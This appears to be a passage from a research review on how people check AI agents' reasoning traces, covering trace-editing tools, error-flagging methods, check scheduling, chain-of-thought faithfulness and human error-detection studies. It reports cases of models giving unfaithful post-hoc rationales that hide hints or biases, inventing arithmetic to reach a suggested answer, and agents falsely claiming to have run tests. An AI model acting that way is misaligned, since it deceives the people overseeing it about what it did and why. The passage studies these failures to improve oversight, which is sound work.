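In the final-answer review, the user gets a written answer and any files the agent has made. They can expand the collapsed steps to look through the agent's actions, or ask the agent about its work. A question that requires new actions starts another round of planning. The agent's explanation may be useful, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same system that produced the answer.

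Mozannar and colleagues measured what human help might add by replacing the user with a language model on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The agent alone completed 30.3% of the tasks. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, although it asked for help on only 10% of the tasks. With a simulated user that had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6%.

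Part of the gain came from the simulated user answering the question when the agent gave no answer, which happened in 18% of tasks in the better-informed condition. The experiment shows that an agent can make good use of a little help from someone who knows more than it does. It does not show whether a person would have noticed a wrong answer that the agent presented confidently.

### Editing the reasoning

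In most chat systems, a user who spots a mistake has to describe it in a message, and the model may still repeat it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user correct the chain of thought directly.

The model doesn't simply carry on writing from the edited line. The researchers found that when they gave it the corrected text as it stood, it often reproduced its old, wrong ending. So the software compares the two versions and treats each part differently:

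1. It shortens the text before the edit and masks the numbers, so that the model is less likely to copy from memory.
2. It marks the user's edit as important.
3. It deletes most of what came after the edit, since those steps may depend on the mistake, but keeps any section headings as a guide.
4. A second language model condenses the result into a new prompt, which goes to the original model together with the original question.

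In the pump example, the buyer would change €0.85 to €0.92 in step three. The later totals would disappear, and the model would recalculate them.

The team compared editing with correction by conversation on a set of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics problems. The model solved 54% on its first attempt. After one round of correction, it had solved 65% with conversation and 75% with editing. After four rounds, it had solved 80% with conversation and 87% with editing. Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens, partly because the model didn't have to reread a long conversation each time.

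An automated program that had the reference solutions made the corrections in the large tests. In a comparison on 200 problems that the model had failed, university students got it to a correct solution within four rounds on 172 problems and the program did so on 150, so the program wasn't an unrealistically good corrector. Still, the large tests measured how well a model follows a good correction, and couldn't show how often an ordinary user without the solution would find the step that needs correcting.

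This responsiveness is a weakness when the user is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may follow a mistaken edit and justify it. A buyer who trusted the old spreadsheet could change a correct rate of €0.92 to €0.85 and get a tidy new derivation that ranks the wrong supplier first. Unlike an approve-or-reject button, an edit can introduce a new error into the reasoning. Correcting an agent's reasoning also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an order.

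### Marking suspect steps

A reviewer has to find a fault before editing can help, and a trace of 100 sentences is a lot to search. Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that marks the sentences that look wrong and shows which later sentences depend on them.

The tool first sorts the sentences by role, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating, and sets aside those with nothing to check. A language model then identifies which earlier sentences each claim relies on. For factual claims, the tool searches the web for evidence. For logical claims, it translates the sentence and its premises into formal statements, and the program Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows.

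The results appear as a row of dots, one for each sentence. Suspect sentences have red dots, with red arcs running to the later sentences they affect. Clicking a red dot shows the evidence against that sentence. In one session, a mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red arcs back to the original mistake, where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

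The designers wanted to miss as few errors as possible, so the tool flags factual claims even when it finds no evidence either way, and logical claims that leave out even a small assumption. It caught 80% of the faulty sentences on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were faulty, was only 31%, compared with 43% for GPT-5. At those rates, the tool would flag about 26 sentences in a trace with ten faulty ones, and about 18 of those flags would be false alarms. Many false alarms come in clusters, because wrongly flagging one sentence can lead the tool to flag others that depend on it.

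Reading 26 sentences is much less work than reading 90, but the reader still has to tell the eight real faults from the 18 false alarms. Participants could usually judge factual mistakes from the evidence on screen, while subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. The 16 participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but no comparison group read the plain text, so the ratings can't show how much the tool improved their accuracy.

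Another approach is to look for places where the model was unsure. The most obvious sign, a word to which the model gave a low probability, can be misleading. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. The model began one sentence with "At", to which it gave a probability of only 25%. "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well, so the low probability was not evidence of uncertainty in its reasoning.

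The method makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent the preceding text inside the model, then measures how much the probability of each word shifts. A sentence's score is the score of its most sensitive word. The probability of "At" barely shifted. Earlier in the same answer, the model had wrongly placed a player called Claire at "left" midfield. The same kind of change lowered the probability of "left" from 77% to 70% and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 22% to 30%.

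The researchers then asked how often the first wrong step was among those with the highest scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their better variant gave these results for two models:

| Share of steps flagged | First wrong step is among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32–36% of responses |
| 20% | 43–50% of responses |

That is well above the 10% and 20% expected by chance. Still, someone who read only the flagged fifth of a faulty response would miss the original mistake at least half the time. Flags like these help reviewers decide where to start reading, but they don't justify skipping the rest of the response.

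In a simulated inspection, the flags did improve results. GPT-5.6 examined the top 10% of steps in answers to precalculus problems and sent its criticisms back to the model that wrote the answers. A small Llama model reached 51% accuracy this way, compared with 43% when the researchers took a majority vote over several answers. As with the simulated users above, the inspector was a strong language model, not a person.

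The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which users of most commercial systems don't have. It is also worse at detecting made-up facts than faulty inferences, and a model can be quite confident in a step that follows from an earlier mistake. The pump agent's uncertainty would probably be low for a rate it had copied from a file. ReasonDiag's web search would be more likely to catch the error, as long as the trace stated the rate and the date. Its logic check would miss it, because the multiplication is correct.

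### How often to interrupt

If nobody can tell which steps are suspect, reviewers can instead check at intervals. The right interval depends on how much effort a check takes and how much work an undetected error wastes. A simple model with invented figures shows the trade-off.

Suppose a person checks an agent's work every *k* steps. Each check takes *c* seconds, each step has a chance *p* of going wrong, and the agent needs *r* seconds to redo a step. Checking then costs *c*/*k* seconds per step. When an error occurs, the agent has to redo the faulty step and everything after it up to the check, which is (*k* + 1)/2 steps on average. So

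cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *pr*(*k* + 1)/2.

The first term falls as checks get further apart and the second rises. The total is lowest at

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pr*)).

If a check takes 30 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong and each step takes 15 seconds to redo, the best interval between checks is about 14 steps. A coding session with 59 actions would then need about four checks.

| Check every | Checking, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
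|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 30.00 | 0.30 | 30.30 |
| 7 steps | 4.29 | 1.20 | 5.49 |
| 14 steps | 2.14 | 2.25 | 4.39 |
| 28 steps | 1.07 | 4.35 | 5.42 |

Checking every step takes a lot of time here, but the interval doesn't have to be exact. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal adds only about a second per step. The formula assumes errors are rare enough that two seldom occur between checks, and it leaves out the time people spend searching for the fault.

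Zhou and colleagues, in *When Should Users Check?*, built a fuller model after watching how eight participants dealt with errors. The participants usually looked at the result, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model gives each of these stages its own length of time and each step its own chance of success.

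For any step where the last check found no errors, the model compares every possible position for the next check. If all the steps up to that position are correct, the person spends time only on the check. If the first error is in between, the person must also read each step up to the error and correct it, and the agent must redo the work from there. The model weights the time for each case by its probability and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

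This schedule, unlike a fixed interval, can concentrate checks where the agent is unreliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed checks closer together in steps six to nine, which succeeded only 75% of the time, than in the other steps, which succeeded at least 90% of the time.

The team then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Steps succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so the agent had roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a task without error. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Most runs contained an error modeled on failures of real agents.

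Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Early errors took about 29% less time to deal with, middle errors about 2% less, and late errors 4.5% more, because the earlier checks had taken time without finding anything. Each check was 38% quicker on average because people only had to think about the most recent steps.

These results are good for efficiency, but the experiment mainly measured time and preference, which don't show how many errors people missed. The model also counts only time, so a wrong flight booking adds only the seconds it takes to redo. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. This would amount to adding something like Magentic-UI's action guard to the schedule.

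As agents get more reliable, the schedule that minimises time has fewer checks. In the 16-step simulation, this schedule included a check after almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only a single check at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time. Even at 99%, about 15% of 16-step runs contain an error, and only that final check can catch it.

Both the simple formula and the fuller model assume that every check finds any error made since the previous one. In the fuller model, once a person has approved a step, all the earlier steps count as correct. But in five of the preliminary study's 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. In three of those trials, all in the cooking game, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find where it had gone wrong.

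Suppose each check catches a persuasive error only 20% of the time, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. If every later check has a new 20% chance of catching an error that was missed, the error survives four checks on average, and the agent keeps building on it. The best interval between checks is then √(2*c*/(*pr*(2/*d* − 1))), where *d* is the detection rate. With the figures above, that is about every five steps instead of every 14.

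If people never return to what they have approved, poor detection makes the best interval longer, because checks save work only on the errors people catch at once. When they catch 20%, the best interval is √(2*c*/(*prd*)), or about 32 steps. That interval minimises time, but people would still approve four out of five persuasive errors. Adding a penalty for wrong results wouldn't change the interval, since the same share of errors gets through at any spacing. More frequent checks would catch a larger share only if a shorter stretch of work made the fault easier to recognise.

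## Whether the steps shown are the steps that produced the answer

The first premise of step-by-step checking is that when an agent's answer is wrong, the error is visible in the steps it shows. But the steps a language model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reviewer wants to learn from the steps.

### Four properties of a trace

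A trace is *plausible* if a typical reader would find it convincing. It is *sound* if its steps are correct and its conclusion follows from them. It is *faithful* if the steps it contains really led to the answer in the way it describes, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that made a difference. People often confuse these properties, but a trace can have one and lack another, as in these invented versions of the pump comparison:

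| What the agent does | The trace is | But it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| It writes: "Supplier B quotes in dollars, and a dollar is worth less than a euro, so B is cheapest." | Plausible | Sound |
| It picks Supplier A because A's file came first in the folder, then writes out a correct comparison that also favours A. | Sound | Faithful |
| It describes accurately how it compared three quotes, but doesn't mention a fourth quote that it couldn't open. | Faithful | Complete |
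| It picks Supplier A because A's file came first, and gives that as its only reason. | Complete | Plausible |

Researchers define faithfulness differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count completeness as part of faithfulness, together with two causal conditions. Each step must be relevant, so that changing it could change the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning, which rules out a justification added afterwards. They require a trace to include the factors that mattered, but not every internal calculation. They also accept that a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning, because the model may have reasoned badly. The original pump trace is an example, because it shows the old exchange rate that the agent used.

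### Which steps readers think mattered

Readers can't see the model's computation, so they have to infer from the text which steps it relied on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people do this.

The researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school maths problems, and split the 30 reasoning texts into sentences. To test whether a sentence affected a later "target" sentence, they deleted the earlier one, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. The model's settings ruled out random variation, so only the deletion could change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new targets on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of two or less as a change and eight or more as no change, and discarded the ratings in between.

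Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the maths problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences. Only one of the four changed the target when the researchers removed it, and participants had to pick that sentence. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without it. The half who scored higher earned a bonus.

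Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

Readers often agreed, however. On 25 of the questions, at least half chose the same sentence. That choice was right only 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 40% according to its results section. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen's, where guessing would have done better.

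In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that repeats the problem's figures is a natural choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model's reasoning turned to what it should find first.

The test can overlook a fact that the model needs if the fact also appears elsewhere. In this example, deleting the sentence with the figures removed no information, because the 60 metres also appeared in the problem itself. The test also measures only the effect on one later sentence, and that sentence may not affect the final answer.

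The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can find errors, because the models solved all the problems correctly and participants never had to judge whether a sentence was true. A reader can see that 20% of 20 isn't 5 without knowing what led the model to do that calculation. The result matters more once a reader has found an error and needs to know which later steps depend on it, or whether the answer would have been different without it.

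Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the final answer directly. Let *V* be the probability that the model will arrive at the answer it eventually gave, judging from the text so far, and *Q* the same probability once it has written the next step. Then

advantage of the step = *Q* − *V*.

They estimated both by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake, and they looked almost equally important. The first didn't change the probability, while the second led to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. In one of their main test sets, fewer than 2% of steps shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points.

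The researchers then asked other language models to identify these consequential steps from the text. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mostly on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest in wrong answers, 55–60% were consequential, which was about the maximum possible. In right answers, only 8–16% were, although about 72% was possible.

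This is fairly encouraging for reviewers, who care most about wrong answers. But Du and colleagues point out that in many wrong answers the consequential step is easy to guess, because it is the statement of the final answer. The judges were AI systems, and the models that wrote the solutions were small.

### The evidence on faithfulness

Early experiments biased the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the bias. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had chosen. *FaithCoT-Bench*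 (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify a predetermined answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. For example, when they deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, interprets this work as showing that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

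Newer models, trained to reason at length, mention such influences more often, but not reliably. When Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different test, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. Barez and colleagues, who report both results, add that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness. However, even a model that mentions every hint may leave out other influences on its answer.

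Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by recalling a pattern for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right result, but it isn't a full account of what the model did.

Unfaithful traces can also cause false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues documented models that made a mistake in one step and later used the right value without acknowledging the correction. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model mistakenly gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then calculates the perimeter with the correct value of 13. A reviewer who rejects the answer because of the 16 rejects a correct result.

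### When the task needs the reasoning

Many of these results come from questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. Defenders of traces argue that the text is more informative on hard tasks, because the model needs it as working memory. In support of this, Du and colleagues found that nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to easier problems did. In a separate test on 100 moral questions, 58% of ordinary responses had a consequential step. Only 15% did when the prompt included an expert's supposed opinion, which suggests that the model had often settled on an answer from the hint before the reasoning began. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the model's continuation follows them, also links the causal role of the text to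 the difficulty of the task.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that text may not explain the computation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. This person would write down results and private abbreviations, but not every calculation.

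They also use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs the list to reach 42, but the list doesn't contain the formula. The program could also store every number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the ten whenever it used one. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the list at face value would misunderstand it. These thought experiments show that a text can be necessary and still mislead a reader, but not how often today's models write such text.

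More capable models also need written reasoning less. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without it, expressing difficulty as a length of time. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% success rate at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the newer figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Still, the argument that traces are informative when a task requires them now covers fewer tasks.

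OpenAI also tested whether a second model could work out from Astra's reasoning what had influenced its answer or which steps it had taken. This was harder than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and Astra still wrote out its reasoning on tasks that can't be done without it. But on some health questions, planted information shifted Astra's answers while even its longer reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to those questions did cite the planted information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though.

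Shorter reasoning can be correct and still difficult to check. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' reasoning on the same problems, using text that stood in for their hidden reasoning. To count the outer electrons in a molecule, Astra wrote only "48+18+36=102". Two other models included the facts that carbon contributes four electrons, hydrogen one and oxygen six. A chemist can fill in these facts, but a reader without chemistry can check only the addition. Weaker AI models had a similar problem. They sometimes failed to give an answer that Astra's compact reasoning already contained, while strong models could use that reasoning with little loss.

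### Summaries in place of traces

Providers that show only summaries hide the full reasoning to protect their intellectual property and limit information leaks, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recovered some of the hidden text and found that it was more detailed than the summaries.

The reasoning may not match the computation, and summarizing it can lose further information. Suppose the pump agent wrote, "The spreadsheet gives 0.85, but it looks old, so I should check this," and then never checked. A summary might reduce this to "Converted the dollar price to euros at 0.85," which is accurate but omits the doubt that would have alerted the buyer.

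Sometimes there is no summary to read, which doesn't mean that the model didn't reason. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study of human rights cases, tested three ways of prompting OpenAI models, and the summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models used roughly 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens on average. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

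### Argument and testimony

A reviewer can treat a trace as an *argument* and check whether its reasons are true and sufficient to support the conclusion, or as *testimony* and trust it as an accurate report of what the system did or why.

An argument can be checked regardless of what produced it. If a model guesses a theorem and then finds a valid proof, the proof is still valid. If the conclusion is wrong, the argument contains a false premise or a bad inference, even if the model reached its answer another way. For checking the argument itself, the first premise of stepwise checking doesn't require faithfulness, but it does require the whole argument to be written out.

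Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint, inventing arithmetic to reach that answer. A reader who didn't know about the hint could still have checked the arithmetic and found it spurious.

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this case. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook knowledge. The justification isn't faithful to how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can still use it to verify that diagnosis. They warn that such justifications may also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. Even if the doctor has good grounds to accept this diagnosis, the justification isn't a good reason to expect the model to handle the next patient well.

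When a step is testimony, such as an agent's report of its own actions, reading the step can't reveal whether it is true. "I ran the tests and they all passed" contains no inference to examine, and it reads the same whether or not the tests were run. Agents do make such false reports, as in the coding session where the log contained no test run, and their descriptions of their own clicks can differ from what happened on the screen. Claims about motives are even harder to check, because a log of actions can't confirm them.

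Most agent tasks involve both uses:

| Task | What the reviewer can check as an argument | What the reviewer has to take as testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing suppliers | The totals follow from the quotes and the exchange rate | The agent considered every quote it received |
| Changing software | The new code meets the specification | The agent ran the tests and changed nothing else |
| Reviewing medical trials | The cited trials support the conclusion | The agent left out no trial that points the other way |
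| Ranking job applicants | The top applicants meet the criteria | Age played no part in the ranking |

A reviewer who has the quotes, the code or the trials to hand can check the claims in the middle column by reading carefully. The claims in the last column need evidence from outside the trace. For claims about actions, that evidence can be a log that the software, not the model, writes automatically. To check a claim of completeness, someone can repeat the search or count the files.

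To find out what influenced an answer, the reviewer has to change something and run the task again, much as Turpin and colleagues did. An employer could change the applicants' ages and see whether the ranking changes, and the pump buyer could put the files in a different order. Rereading the steps can't replace such a test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly says that whether a model needed its reasoning to reach the answer "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

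The two uses overlap when an argument depends on which evidence the agent selected. Every trial cited in a medical review may be real and accurately described, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the agent's assurance that it didn't ignore other relevant trials. A mathematical proof needs no such assurance, but the further a task is from mathematics, the more a reviewer who thinks they are only checking an argument is also relying on the agent's testimony.

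Many people already rely on chain of thought being faithful, meaning that the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and about 22% had a method or safety claim that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Ought's factored cognition avoided much of this problem because each stage used the written answers to the small tasks before it. A single model that writes a chain of thought can reach its answer without using that text. Having the model answer sub-questions separately partly prevents this, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2023 that breaking questions down made the reasoning more faithful. Reviewers still can't see how the model computed each sub-answer, but they know what information passed from one step to the next.

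## Whether people can recognise a faulty step

Even when the trace shows the error in full, the reader still has to recognise that the step is wrong, without rejecting the correct steps around it. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on school arithmetic, where a solution takes a few lines and most adults could redo the sums.

### Planting an error

To score a reader, researchers need to know beforehand whether a solution is faulty and where. They usually take a correct solution and alter one step, a method called error injection. One problem from these experiments asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50 square feet. A researcher could inject a unit error by writing that 120 inches is 12 feet, which leads to an answer of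 60 square feet.

When researchers insert a mistake into a solution, they can score whether people notice it and whether they identify the faulty step. They can measure the false alarm rate by including unaltered solutions, and they can show the same mistake in several layouts. However, because somebody chose the mistake, it may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves.

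### The same steps in four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on solutions of four to seven steps. There were nine types of planted error, including wrong calculations, wrong units, invented facts, contradictions and missing steps. Each student judged ten solutions in a single layout, with no time limit, and typed in the number of the faulty step if they thought there was one.

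| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The three interactive layouts kept the problem on screen beside the solution, summarised its figures and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. All three beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on both accuracy measures, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Because they shared so many features, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The differences in time between pairs of layouts were not significant. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, localisation and time, which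 is almost certainly a slip, so the comparisons between pairs are the better evidence.)

The accuracy figures mostly reflect the detection rate, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who marked everything as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than the average for any layout. With plain text, students must have caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on how they handled the one correct solution. Students judged only about 31 correct solutions per layout, so the experiment gives little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought would tire people out.

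An appendix charts accuracy by type of error. The layouts did not differ significantly for any of the nine types, though diagrams and the other interactive layouts mostly scored a little higher. Each student saw each type once, so these comparisons also involve only about 31 judgments per layout, too few to detect any but a large difference. The advantage of the interactive layouts doesn't seem to come from one kind of mistake.

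### When more structure made errors harder to place

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that it got right in all six. For the error-finding task, they took nine of these and planted a single wrong calculation or premise in some of the traces, which averaged just under four steps.

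Fifty participants each saw one such problem in all six formats, with sound reasoning in some and altered reasoning in others. In every format, they noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the faulty traces. The formats differed in how well people could locate the error and how often they objected to sound reasoning.

| Format | False alarms | Right step, among those who named a step | Right step, among all faulty traces |
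|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% |
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% |
| Several chains with a majority vote | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% |
| Plan first, then solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% |
| Series of sub-questions | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% |
| General template, then solution | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% |

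The last column includes people who missed the error and people who answered "I cannot determine", which counted as noticing a fault. Readers of the plan-first format had just four steps to choose from, but they found the faulty one only half the time. Still, 26% of participants called this format the most helpful overall, more than chose any other. Plain chain of thought was chosen by 22%.

Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred formats with which they performed worse, but this is only partly fair to the sub-question format. More participants chose it than any other format as the easiest for identifying where reasoning went wrong, and participants using it correctly located 19 of 21 errors. It produced the most false alarms, but it differed from plain chain of thought by only three judgments.

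Chance variation among readers is unlikely to explain the localisation gap between plain chain of thought and the plan-first format. But each format had only six altered traces, so one or two awkwardly placed errors could have lowered a score. The follow-up question, which asked what kind of mistake the step contained, offers slight evidence of this. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan-first trace classified the mistake correctly, compared with 39% across all formats.

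### Reconciling the two results

"Plain" meant different things in the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues' plain text was a continuous explanation that students had to divide into steps themselves. Lim and colleagues displayed every format as a list of steps, so their plain chain of thought was closer to the one-step-at-a-time layout that raised accuracy in the earlier experiment.

The meaning of "structure" also differed between the studies. Zhou and colleagues marked up a single solution and displayed it in four ways, so the reasoning stayed the same. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-5 a different prompt for each format, and it wrote different text each time. They acknowledge that length, wording and detail may explain some of their results. A plan or a general template also adds material that the reader has to check. A wrong assumption in the plan reappears in the solution, and a reader could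 reasonably locate the error in either place.

How the studies presented the problems may also have mattered. Zhou and colleagues' students saw each problem once, and nearly every solution was wrong. Lim and colleagues' participants saw one problem six times, with roughly equal numbers of sound and faulty traces in most formats. By the third version, a participant might well have known the answer and been checking the traces against it. This could help explain why almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, even in formats where they struggled to identify the error.

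Both results fit the conclusion that separating the steps and keeping the relevant facts in view helps, but that extra layers of explanation can get in the way. The pump buyer would benefit from seeing "$104,000 = €88,400" on its own line beside the current exchange rate. A paragraph about the agent's general strategy for comparing suppliers would give them more to read without making the old rate easier to spot.

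### Errors the model made by itself

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a reasoning trace for people who have to check it. Each step states its goal, premises and result, and repeats whatever context a reader needs to check it on its own. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can write a correction there, and the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest.

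Schröppel compared this format with a standard chain of thought in an online experiment with 80 people. The problems were again grade-school arithmetic, but the model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the errors itself. Each participant saw two problems that it had solved correctly and two that it had got wrong.

| | Format written for users | Standard chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
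| Wrong answers successfully corrected, among people who recognised a mistake | 36% | 60% |
| Rated usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Rated ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |

Users found the new format significantly more useful and easier to use. On average, they were worse at judging and correcting answers with it, but neither difference was significant. Making each step self-contained roughly tripled the length of the responses, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefits.

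Scores were low in both groups. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would have given 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format and 24 of the 43 with the standard one recognised any mistake. The other 43 of the 80 participants recognised neither of the wrong answers they saw.

These counts and the accuracy scores together set bounds on the detection rate. In the group with the new format, the rate was at most 35%, because only 35% of people caught any errors, and at least about 24%, the rate that would produce 62% accuracy if nobody rejected a right answer. For the standard format, it was between about 36% and 56%. By the same kind of calculation, Zhou and colleagues' students caught at least 71% of planted errors in plain text.

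Several differences between the experiments could explain the drop. Llama solves about 95% of these problems, so the ones it fails are likely to be unusually tricky or ambiguous, and a reader may misunderstand them in the same way. An altered step sits in an otherwise correct solution and may clash with it. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Hard2Verify* that errors injected to test AI checkers may not represent the ones models produce naturally.

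Approving an answer was also easier than rejecting it. Participants who accepted an answer moved on to the next problem, while those who rejected it had to explain the mistake and then judge a new answer. The best quarter of participants received a bonus, but the extra work may still have discouraged some people from objecting. The participants were also recruited online, and Schröppel excluded those who repeatedly copied text, to stop them from using outside tools. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that high detection rates on planted errors don't guarantee high rates on a model's own mistakes, even when the mathematics is easy.

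### From four steps to a long trace

An agent's trace can be much longer than any of these solutions, so false alarms add up. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, readers of plain chain of thought raised a false alarm on 7.7% of correct traces, which averaged around four steps. If they raised false alarms independently at the same rate per step, they would have about a 71% chance of raising at least one over the 59 actions of the median coding session described earlier. At the sub-question format's rate of 20.8%, the chance would be about 97%. Readers might become more lenient as they went on, but then they would probably miss more errors.

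Harder steps also take longer to judge. Zhou and colleagues' students spent about a minute on each solution, or roughly ten seconds a step. Pandit and colleagues had annotators, most with advanced degrees, label 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written answers to recent mathematical olympiad problems. Labelling and three rounds of review took more than 500 hours, an average of about 16 minutes a step, even though the annotators had the official solutions for reference.

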